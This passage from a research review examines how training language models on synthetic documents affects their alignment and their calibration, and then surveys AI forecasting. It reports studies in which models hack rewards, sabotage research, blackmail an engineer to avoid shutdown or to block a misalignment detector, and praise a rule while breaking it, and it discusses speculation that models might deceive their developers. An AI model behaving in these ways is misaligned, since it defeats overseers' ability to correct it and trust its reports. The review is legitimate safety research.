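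Documents about misaligned AI had much less effect. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so these documents moved the model from a slight preference for the aligned action to roughly no preference. They made no difference on the other questions. This modestly supports the worry that training on stories about dangerous AI makes models dangerous, although the lower rates after filtering also support it.

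All four models then had the same post-training, including finetuning on about two million conversations and preference training. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. Even the model trained on misaligned documents chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

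A developer could get most of the effect of documents about aligned AI by adding them after pretraining, without pretraining a new model. The researchers trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them about aligned AI. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Training on aligned documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

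These figures warrant caution. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and post-training didn't include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers now use. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

### Conduct and credence

Tice and colleagues measured which actions models choose, not the probabilities they assign to claims about AI. The two are close for a base model. When a prompt presents the text as coming from an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would do, so its choice partly reflects its predictions about AI assistants. After post-training, the model answers more as a particular character, which may behave differently from how the model predicts AI in general will behave, just as an honest person can expect most politicians to lie.

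*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such a gap in Anthropic's models. In a test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model was relying on expectations from pretraining, where many stories portray AI as dangerous. Models they trained on documents about Claude's character also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

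A model trained on the entry about trustworthy assistants might therefore behave better while still assigning a high probability to misconduct by other AI systems. Or it might learn to predict good conduct without behaving any better itself. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would have to ask the same model how likely an unnamed company's AI is to deceive its users, and test whether the model itself deceives users.

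### The topic may matter more than the verdict

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents about a single kind of misconduct. One set described a fictional Claude that often exploits flaws in its tasks to get a higher reward, and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set included examples of the behaviour. Training on the first set raised a small Claude model's rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, while training on the second set instead lowered it to 2.9%.

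Both sets, however, made the models more likely to reason about getting a high reward. In the largest model tested, the share of answers with such reasoning rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the first set and to 2.2% after training on the second. Some documents in the second set claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, which may have prompted the model to reason about reward. Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects and greatly weakened the others.

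OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the documents from Tice and colleagues on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI. They left a third copy unchanged. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

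On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. The order disappeared in more realistic tests. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven conversation tests, and the copy trained on misaligned documents behaved better on one of the other two. Both copies did at least as well as the untrained one on every conversation test. When the copies had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

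OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind might make misconduct more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. This would also explain why, in Tice and colleagues' study, the model trained on misaligned documents did better after post-training than the ordinary one. If the explanation is right, a 2045 history of an AI disaster and one of an AI success could have similar effects on a model's conduct. They would probably have different effects on its credence about what happened, since the experiments on implanted facts found that models learn the particular claim a document makes.

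Anthropic has had better results with documents that explain how an AI should behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories and other documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour. The company has used these techniques, along with others, on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

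Differences in post-training may partly explain why the result differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic's post-training rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described, while OpenAI left that conduct out of its post-training to isolate the documents' effect. But the documents, models and tests also differed, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered.

In Anthropic's first experiment, training on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories also reduced misconduct. A novel set in 2045 may therefore change how a model behaves even if the model never treats its events as fact. A model can learn what a character is like, and imitate it, without believing that the character existed.

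### Documents about animal welfare

How much weight to give animals is a disputed question of value that no later event will settle. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether invented documents could change how a model approaches this question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 synthetic documents written as institutional reports and policy papers. The documents claimed that well-trained AI assistants come to empathise with other beings without being taught to, and some attributed this to recent research at Berkeley. None of them told the model to care about animals. In effect, the documents described the behaviour the researchers hoped to produce as if it were already established.

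To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning. Another model judged each answer against up to 13 criteria, such as considering the animals' interests and suggesting less harmful alternatives. The model trained on documents met 77% of the criteria. A copy trained on a similar number of conversations, in which an assistant gave compassionate answers, met 40%.

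The advantage did not last. After finetuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were about 52%. Tice and colleagues found a more durable effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect may have been less durable because they trained on their documents after the model had already learned to act as an assistant. But Tice and colleagues also used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million.

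The comparison between documents and conversations isn't fair, because the model trained on documents saw about 27 times as many relevant tokens. In a better-controlled test, the researchers compared the animal documents with documents about urban density from the same pipeline. The scores were 56% and 45%, a much smaller gap. The model trained on animal documents also showed more compassion towards people, who did not appear in its documents. This is some evidence that it had learned a general attitude, though the test had only 15 questions.

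Because there is no outcome to compare with, nobody can say whether the new attitude made the model better or worse calibrated. But the documents did contain claims that evidence could test. They consistently portrayed concern for animals as bringing more efficiency and innovation, which is only sometimes true. A model might learn this as a general fact and become overconfident about the costs of a new welfare law, but the researchers didn't test for that. They did score whether answers avoided unwarranted certainty, and the model trained on documents did better than the one trained on conversations. They don't report whether it did better than the original model.

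They also found that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, although they give no figures for this. *Believe It or Not* found that the credibility of named institutions made little difference to whether a model accepted a false fact. Authority might matter more for attitudes than for facts, but an informal observation is not enough to establish this.

### When later training points the other way

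A developer who trains a model on documents about trustworthy AI wants the effect to last when the model learns new tasks. The experiment by Jose and Stastny described earlier shows that it may not. After training on documents that approved of reward hacking, their model rated even its own examples of reward hacking more favourably, but learning to reward hack still made it misaligned in unrelated ways.

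The same message worked when the researchers put it in the prompt during the later training. Models told there that reward hacking was acceptable learned to do it without becoming more misaligned in general. Putting the message in the documents changed what models said about reward hacking, but apparently not what they learned from doing it.

Jose and Stastny think the documents may even have strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment, which would explain why the documents made the outcome worse. Before the later training began, the documents also increased misconduct in one test, where the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misalignment.

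The study's more successful set of about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. Neither the documents nor the later training alone had much effect on the model's moral reasoning, but together they made it much more likely to reason from consequences. These results come from one model and one training environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have overcome the old association too.

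Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that documents can determine how a model interprets later training. They trained one model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then trained both models on the same conversations about cheese. The first model came to prefer affordable art and clothing, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The conversations were consistent with both explanations, so the documents could determine which one each model learned.

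A small amount of contrary evidence can undo this effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter that shares out the work by fixed rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. They then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew selected under the charter was also the cheapest.

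When the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the finetuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as much as before. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing, sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew anyway.

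Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, in an artificial setting. But like Jose and Stastny, they found that a model's statements about a subject can stay the same while its conduct changes completely. For the entry about trustworthy assistants, the self-fulfilling effect could therefore fail without any sign in the model's answers. The model might still predict that AI assistants will behave well after training on a few examples had made it behave badly. Its forecast would then be overconfident, and asking for another forecast would not reveal the problem.

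Good behaviour can also depend on the prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained on documents built around an invented word, then finetuned to give risky advice with that word in the prompt. The aim was to keep the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary prompts. When the researchers put the word back in the prompt, misconduct rose sharply, to about the level of a model without this protection.

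### If models detect the fabrication

The blog post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (June 2026) argues that invented documents about good AI could make capable models distrust their developers. According to the post, models should be able to recognise the documents as fabricated because language models wrote them, nothing else in the training text refers to them, and models are good at inferring where a text comes from. The post cites implicit meta-learning, in which models learn less from unreliable sources, as a reason to expect models to treat fabricated documents differently from real ones.

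The post then argues that the personality a model takes on during post-training has to fit what it has learned about itself, including that its developers tried to shape its view of the world with false documents. One role that fits, familiar from fiction, is the child who discovers that their parents have lied about the outside world and rebels. A model that took on this role might deceive its developers in return. The post calls this speculative and recommends honest training data instead. It gives Claude's constitution as an example, because the constitution sets out ethical principles without trying to change the model's factual beliefs.

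One commenter objected that there is no empirical evidence for such resentment, and that a model without good examples from pretraining might be more likely to resent its later training. The commenter also pointed out that developers don't need to lie, since they could tell the model that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose. The author agreed that this would be worth doing.

Earlier experiments support this suggestion. Warnings that documents were false did little to stop models from learning plausible claims, and Anthropic's stories improved conduct even though they were clearly fictional. Developers might therefore be able to label documents honestly and keep most of the benefit. Honest labeling is more promising for stories about good character than for the 2045 entry, whose effect on credence depends on the model accepting a particular claim about the future.

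The same reply cited *Believe It or Not* as evidence that the source of a document hardly affects what a model learns from it. The author answered that the study used about 20 million tokens per claim, whereas Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text in total. The author added that claims which contradict basic knowledge are already harder to implant and are represented differently inside the model. As models learn more about the world, the same might become true of claims in documents about AI. This concern is reasonable, but it only supports the first half of the argument, that models will give less weight to invented documents. It does not show that they will become hostile to the people who wrote them.

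Another reply was that a model would have to understand its situation while reading the documents, or remember them in detail later and reason about them. By then, the documents would already have given post-training a good starting point. The model would also have trained on many other synthetic texts, for example to learn about science, and might have no reason to object to these in particular. The author replied that a model could store real and invented documents differently in pretraining and draw on that difference once it had a personality. The author also thought that texts that make claims about the world are more likely to cause distrust than exercises that teach a skill.

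Nobody in the discussion cited an experiment that measured distrust. Jose and Stastny found extra misconduct before any later training, which shows that documents about AI can have unintended effects. But they suggest that the model may have viewed the belief itself negatively, which is a simpler explanation than distrust. A direct test would train models on labelled and unlabelled versions of the same documents, show each model how its developers had made the documents, and measure whether it became less cooperative.

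Later comments on *Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggested that developers could give more weight to real documents that encourage cooperation, though there may not be enough of them. Developers could also ask a current model whether it consents to a planned change in its training, or explain the change in a way that would still be acceptable once the model knew its purpose.

A retrospective document would be less likely than a story to pass that last test. After 2031, any model with access to the news can check an entry that reports how AI assistants behaved that year. If the entry says they behaved well and they didn't, the model will have direct evidence that its developers trained it on a false account of systems like itself.

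## What training on settled outcomes does to calibration

Documents about one invented outcome may also change a model's credences in things the documents never mention. This matters because calibration depends on all of a model's credences together. In an experiment with truth probes, models separated plain truths from plain falsehoods less sharply after training on false documents. But training on unrelated mathematics had a similar effect, so the falsehoods may not have been the cause.

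### Plain truths and falsehoods

The experimenter finetuned copies of two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, on documents about three outlandish claims. The experimenter trained each copy on only one of three sets: 40,000 documents that gave bad instructions for baking cakes, 60,000 that reported that astronomers had discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024, or 80,000 that claimed the results of calculations depend on where in the world they are done. For comparison, the experimenter trained more copies of the larger model on 80,000 examples from each of three ordinary datasets.

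The probe was the kind that Wang and colleagues built from correct and incorrect translations, with its output converted to a number between 0 and 1. The experimenter applied it to 40 simple statements that had nothing to do with the documents, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". These are the average scores in the larger model:

| Training data | True statements | False statements |
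|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False documents about cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| False documents about a dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| False documents about calculations | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Conversations about air travel | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Truthful conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 |

In this model, the false documents mostly lowered the scores of true statements. If the scores reflect credences, the model became less sure of true statements but hardly more willing to accept false ones. In the smaller model, the average score for false statements rose instead, from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18, while the average for true ones stayed between 0.92 and 0.96. This is closer to the result of the real-or-fictional test, where models trained on a false fact accepted more invented things as real.

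Finetuning on the mathematics problems reduced the gap between true and false statements by 0.13, compared with an average of 0.15 for the false documents and 0.10 for the false documents about cakes. The experimenter suggests that changing the subject matter can also affect how a model represents truth. The two sets of conversations left the scores almost unchanged, so finetuning doesn't always have this effect. But conversations differ from synthetic documents in form as well as in truthfulness. A fairer comparison would use synthetic documents about a true fact, and Sutradhar and Roger's experiment also lacked these.

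The amount of text may matter too. In the larger model, the gap shrank more with each larger set of false documents, but the smaller model showed no such pattern. New probes fitted after training showed the same loss of separation, so an outdated probe doesn't fully explain the effect.

### Related claims

For each false claim, the experimenter had a language model generate statements that the claim would make more likely, then checked them by hand and used 20. If astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet, for example, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula. The table shows the average scores before and after training:

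| False claim | Claim itself, 3 billion weights | Related statements, 3 billion weights | Claim itself, 8 billion weights | Related statements, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Calculations | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

The smaller model's scores for related statements rose in all three cases, but its scores for unrelated statements also changed, when they should have stayed the same. The larger model was more specific, and its scores for related statements rose only for the claim about calculations. A model that learned from the 2045 entry that Mars had life might therefore also become too confident about life on Europa, but two models are too few to show how this depends on size.

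Scores near 0 or 1 moved more than scores near 0.5. Low scores tended to rise and high ones to fall. The rank correlation between starting score and change was −0.67 for the related statements and −0.39 for their negations. Measurement noise would produce some of this, because an extreme first reading tends to be followed by a more average one. But unrelated statements showed no such trend, so noise is probably not the whole explanation. This result doesn't contradict the finding in *Believe It or Not* that a model agrees more readily with an implanted claim it already found plausible, because it is about neighbouring claims.

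Reading these scores as probabilities is risky. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, so the average score for the related statements and the average for their negations should too. In the smaller model, before any training on false documents, these averages added up to 1.20 for the dwarf planet and 1.23 for the calculations.

### Scoring one-sided documents

No experiment seems to have trained a model on retrospective documents about many open questions and then scored its forecasts. But the scoring rules from Section 1 show how much worse we should expect those forecasts to score if the documents move the model's credences by a given amount.

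Suppose that 60% of a large set of open questions will resolve yes, and that the model can't tell which ones. If it gives every question a credence of 0.6, its expected scores are

Brier score: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

log loss: −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673

Now suppose that a developer trains the model on documents in which every question has resolved yes, and its credences rise to 0.95. The expected scores become

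Brier score: 0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625

log loss: −0.6 × ln 0.95 − 0.4 × ln 0.05 = 1.229

The trained model does worse than a forecaster who answers 50% to every question, which requires no knowledge of the questions and gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. Training raises the Brier score by 0.1225, the square of the 0.35 by which the credence moved away from the true frequency. Because the shift is squared, small shifts have little effect on the score. If the documents had raised the credence only to 0.65, the Brier score would have risen by 0.0025, and detecting the difference would take a very large set of questions.

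### Drawing the outcomes at random

The developer might try to avoid this by choosing each invented outcome at random, with a 60% probability of yes. About 60% of the documents would then report a yes, which matches the real frequency. If the model learned only how often the answer to such questions is yes, its credence would stay at 0.6 and its scores would not change.

But the model might also learn the outcome given for each question. Suppose it gives 0.95 to questions answered yes in the documents and 0.05 to the rest. Its average credence is then 0.59, close to the true rate of 60%. Yet 60% of the questions in each group actually resolve yes, because the outcomes in the documents were drawn independently of the real ones.

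| Outcomes in the documents | Credence after training | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| Yes for every question | 0.95 | 0.3625 | 1.229 |
| One outcome per question, yes for 60% of questions | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.4345 | 1.465 |
| Both outcomes for every question, yes in 60% of its documents | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.673 |

Drawing one outcome per question is worse than always writing yes, because the invented outcomes are wrong more often. A document that says yes is right 60% of the time. A random draw is right when both it and reality come out yes or both come out no, which happens with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In general, if the documents are right with probability a and the model gives 0.95 to whatever they report, its expected Brier score is

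0.0025a + 0.9025(1 − a) = 0.9025 − 0.9a

This is below 0.24 only when a is greater than about 0.74. Under the log loss, the documents would have to be correct about 79% of the time. An author with insight into the questions could reach that accuracy on easy ones, but would be unlikely to on questions that divide informed people.

The last row of the table assumes that the developer writes many documents about each question, 60% of which report a yes. A model that pools these documents would keep its credence of 0.6. The answers from Churina and colleagues' models were fairly close to what such pooling would produce, although one model's token scores were more extreme than the mix of texts justified.

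How much the model learns about each question probably depends on how many documents cover it. In the *FictionalQA* experiment, models trained on a few documents about each of many invented events mainly learned what such events are like, which corresponds to keeping the credence at 0.6. Training on thousands of consistent documents about a single claim usually makes the model believe it, which corresponds to moving the credence to 0.95 or 0.05.

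Training documents can have the correct overall frequency of yes outcomes and still make a model's forecasts worse. Suppose that half of the questions have a 90% chance of yes and the other half 30%, which again averages 60%. A model that assigns these probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.15. If documents with 60% yes outcomes moved all its credences to 0.6, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but its score would worsen to 0.24 because its forecasts would no longer separate likely events from unlikely ones. To avoid that, the developer would have to draw each question's outcome using that question's own probability.

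### Counterfactual news for training forecasters

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose something similar for models that predict world events. They would like to train such models on events from before the knowledge cutoff, because later events are far fewer and may all come from one unusual period, such as an economic boom. But a model that remembers how an event turned out can answer without searching for evidence or reasoning, so it learns little about forecasting. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest changing some of the outcomes.

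Their example is the third launch of SpaceX's Starship rocket, in March 2024, which they count as a success. The developer would ask a model how likely success had been at various earlier dates, then choose a date when the outcome was uncertain, such as one in January when the model's estimate was 60%. The training material would consist of real news up to that date, followed by articles that a model invents in chronological order, leading towards a failed launch, perhaps with reports of trouble in an engine test. The forecasting model would get all the real and invented articles as search results and predict the outcome from a date between the chosen one and the launch.

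The developer would then sample events and branching dates according to the predicted probabilities. Lee and colleagues say this step is meant to minimize the distortion of overall event probabilities. For example, suppose that 100 launches each had a 60% chance of success and that 60 succeeded. Reversing every outcome would leave 40 successes. But redrawing every outcome at 60% would turn about 24 successes into failures and about 24 failures into successes, keeping the total at about 60.

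Lee and colleagues didn't test the proposal, and two problems could undermine it. The probabilities would come from a model that may already have information about the launch's outcome, which could affect its estimate of how likely success looked in January. The writer of the invented articles also knows the outcome, and so might fill the news before a failed launch with engine trouble, when real news may contain no warning. A model trained on such articles could learn to give too much weight to small signs and become overconfident about real launches.

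The invented articles also have a different role from the 2045 entry. In any forecasting exercise, the search results should stop at the date of the forecast. If they do, the model never reads that the launch failed, and the outcome affects it only through the reward for its forecast.

Rewards can harm calibration as well, even when the outcomes are real. An event with a 60% chance either happens or doesn't, so its label in the training data is 1 or 0. If the model trains on the same question many times, it gets the most reward by answering 100% or 0%, whatever the evidence was. Lee and colleagues warn that models can drift towards these extreme answers after enough passes through the data.

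One proposed remedy is to use prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For a rare kind of event, the price is often a better guide to the underlying probability than a single outcome. However, a model trained only on prices would struggle to do better than the market. An earlier forecasting study by Halawi and colleagues combined prices and outcomes by accepting any forecast within 15 percentage points of the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

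### Training on real outcomes

Chandak and colleagues trained models on real outcomes using OpenForesight, their dataset of 52,000 forecasting questions. They took care to keep the answers out of the text the trained model read. One language model wrote up to three questions about each news article, and a second model checked them. The second model rejected about 60% of the questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer.

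More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their own wording, despite instructions to avoid this. The checking model fixed about 90% of these cases by rewriting or rejecting the questions, and a simple text search caught the rest. Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaked answers removed improved the model, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more. The 2026 version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, attributes the harm to shortcuts the model learned from the unfiltered questions.

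All the answers in that comparison came from real news, so true outcomes alone don't make training useful. A model that can copy the answer from the question can be right without weighing evidence. Retrospective documents also state their outcomes, so a model trained on them could learn what happened without getting better at judging what is likely. The parallel is loose, because the models in that comparison were trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers, not to predict documents.

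The researchers also guarded against information from the future. They used a fixed monthly archive of news instead of a live search engine, since publishers update old articles and search rankings can reflect later events. For each question, the model received only articles published at least a month before the resolution date. Training questions ended in April 2025, when Qwen3's developers released the model. The test consisted of 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets that had supplied no training questions, and the researchers looked at the results only at the end. Some articles report an event late, so the model that wrote the questions also proposed a resolution date for each one, and the researchers used the earlier of that date and the article's publication date. For the test questions, a model with web search also looked for the earliest date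 on which each question resolved. The researchers skipped this step for the training data to save money.

### Why the reward matters

Each answer in OpenForesight is a short text, such as a name, with a probability q that it is right. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score so that a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has a probability c of being right, the expected score is

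c × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − c) × q² = 2cq − q²

The expected score is highest when q = c, so the model does best by reporting its probability honestly, but that maximum is only c². On a hard question where the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.01, while answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero scores 0. A model trained on this reward alone gave that "Unknown" answer on about 40% of questions.

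The researchers therefore added one point for every correct answer. On the hard question, an honest guess is then worth 0.11. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so the best probability to state is still c. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" on only about 4% of questions and became more accurate, while its adapted Brier score stayed as good.

They also tried a reward for correct answers alone, with no penalty for misplaced confidence. With this reward, the model's adapted Brier score was below zero, which is worse than stating a probability of zero every time. The questions and outcomes were the same in all three cases, so training on what really happened doesn't guarantee good calibration. Much of the good calibration seems to have come from the reward for honest probabilities. Ordinary training on documents also uses a proper scoring rule, but it scores the model's predictions of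 the document's words, regardless of what really happened.

The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better adapted Brier score on the test than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 15 times as many weights. Its calibration also improved on three sets of factual and reasoning questions unrelated to forecasting. In the probe experiment, by contrast, training on a single false claim made unrelated truths and falsehoods harder to tell apart. The two experiments also used different methods, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from whether the training material was true.

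Training only on questions with open-ended answers didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers added 2,000 such questions. They also checked whether the model's probabilities for long-range questions obeyed the rules of probability. In the main text, violations fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but in the detailed results the overall reductions are 15% and 4%. On one of the simplest checks, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the model got worse by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second. So a model can become better calibrated on average while some of its probabilities become less consistent with each other.

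### How good AI forecasters are now

The strongest AI forecasters are far better than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025 and now roughly match expert humans on short-term questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

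On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 20 points means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a gap of 0.26 points means about 0.3% less. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest, including first, he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He has been working with a company that builds such systems.

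ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

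Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, disputes the result. In *Not So Fast*, the company reports that language models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also argues that an AI system tied to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts to news.

Results from ForecastBench give some support to the worry about market prices. ForecastBench gives participants the current price for each market question, and Dominus (2026) compared their forecasts with it. By 11 August, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price. No forecaster, including Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. A good score on these questions may therefore come largely from the market price. If retrospective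 documents had distorted a model's credences, the model could still score well by copying the price, so a test for such damage should withhold prices.

These contests also provide little evidence about questions like life on Mars, because contest questions resolve within weeks or months. And unlike the models in most experiments on implanted facts, the leading systems usually search for recent news and combine several forecasts, which might correct a credence that training had distorted.

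Smaller models respond less to new evidence. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later news item. They compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the human forecasters' combined estimate. The models often moved in the right direction but much too little, and neither their stated confidence nor their token probabilities were well calibrated against the human forecasts. Models of about this size changed their answers readily after training on thousands of invented documents. If they respond as weakly to news about Mars in a prompt, finding real evidence through a search might do little to correct what they had learned from the 2045 entry.
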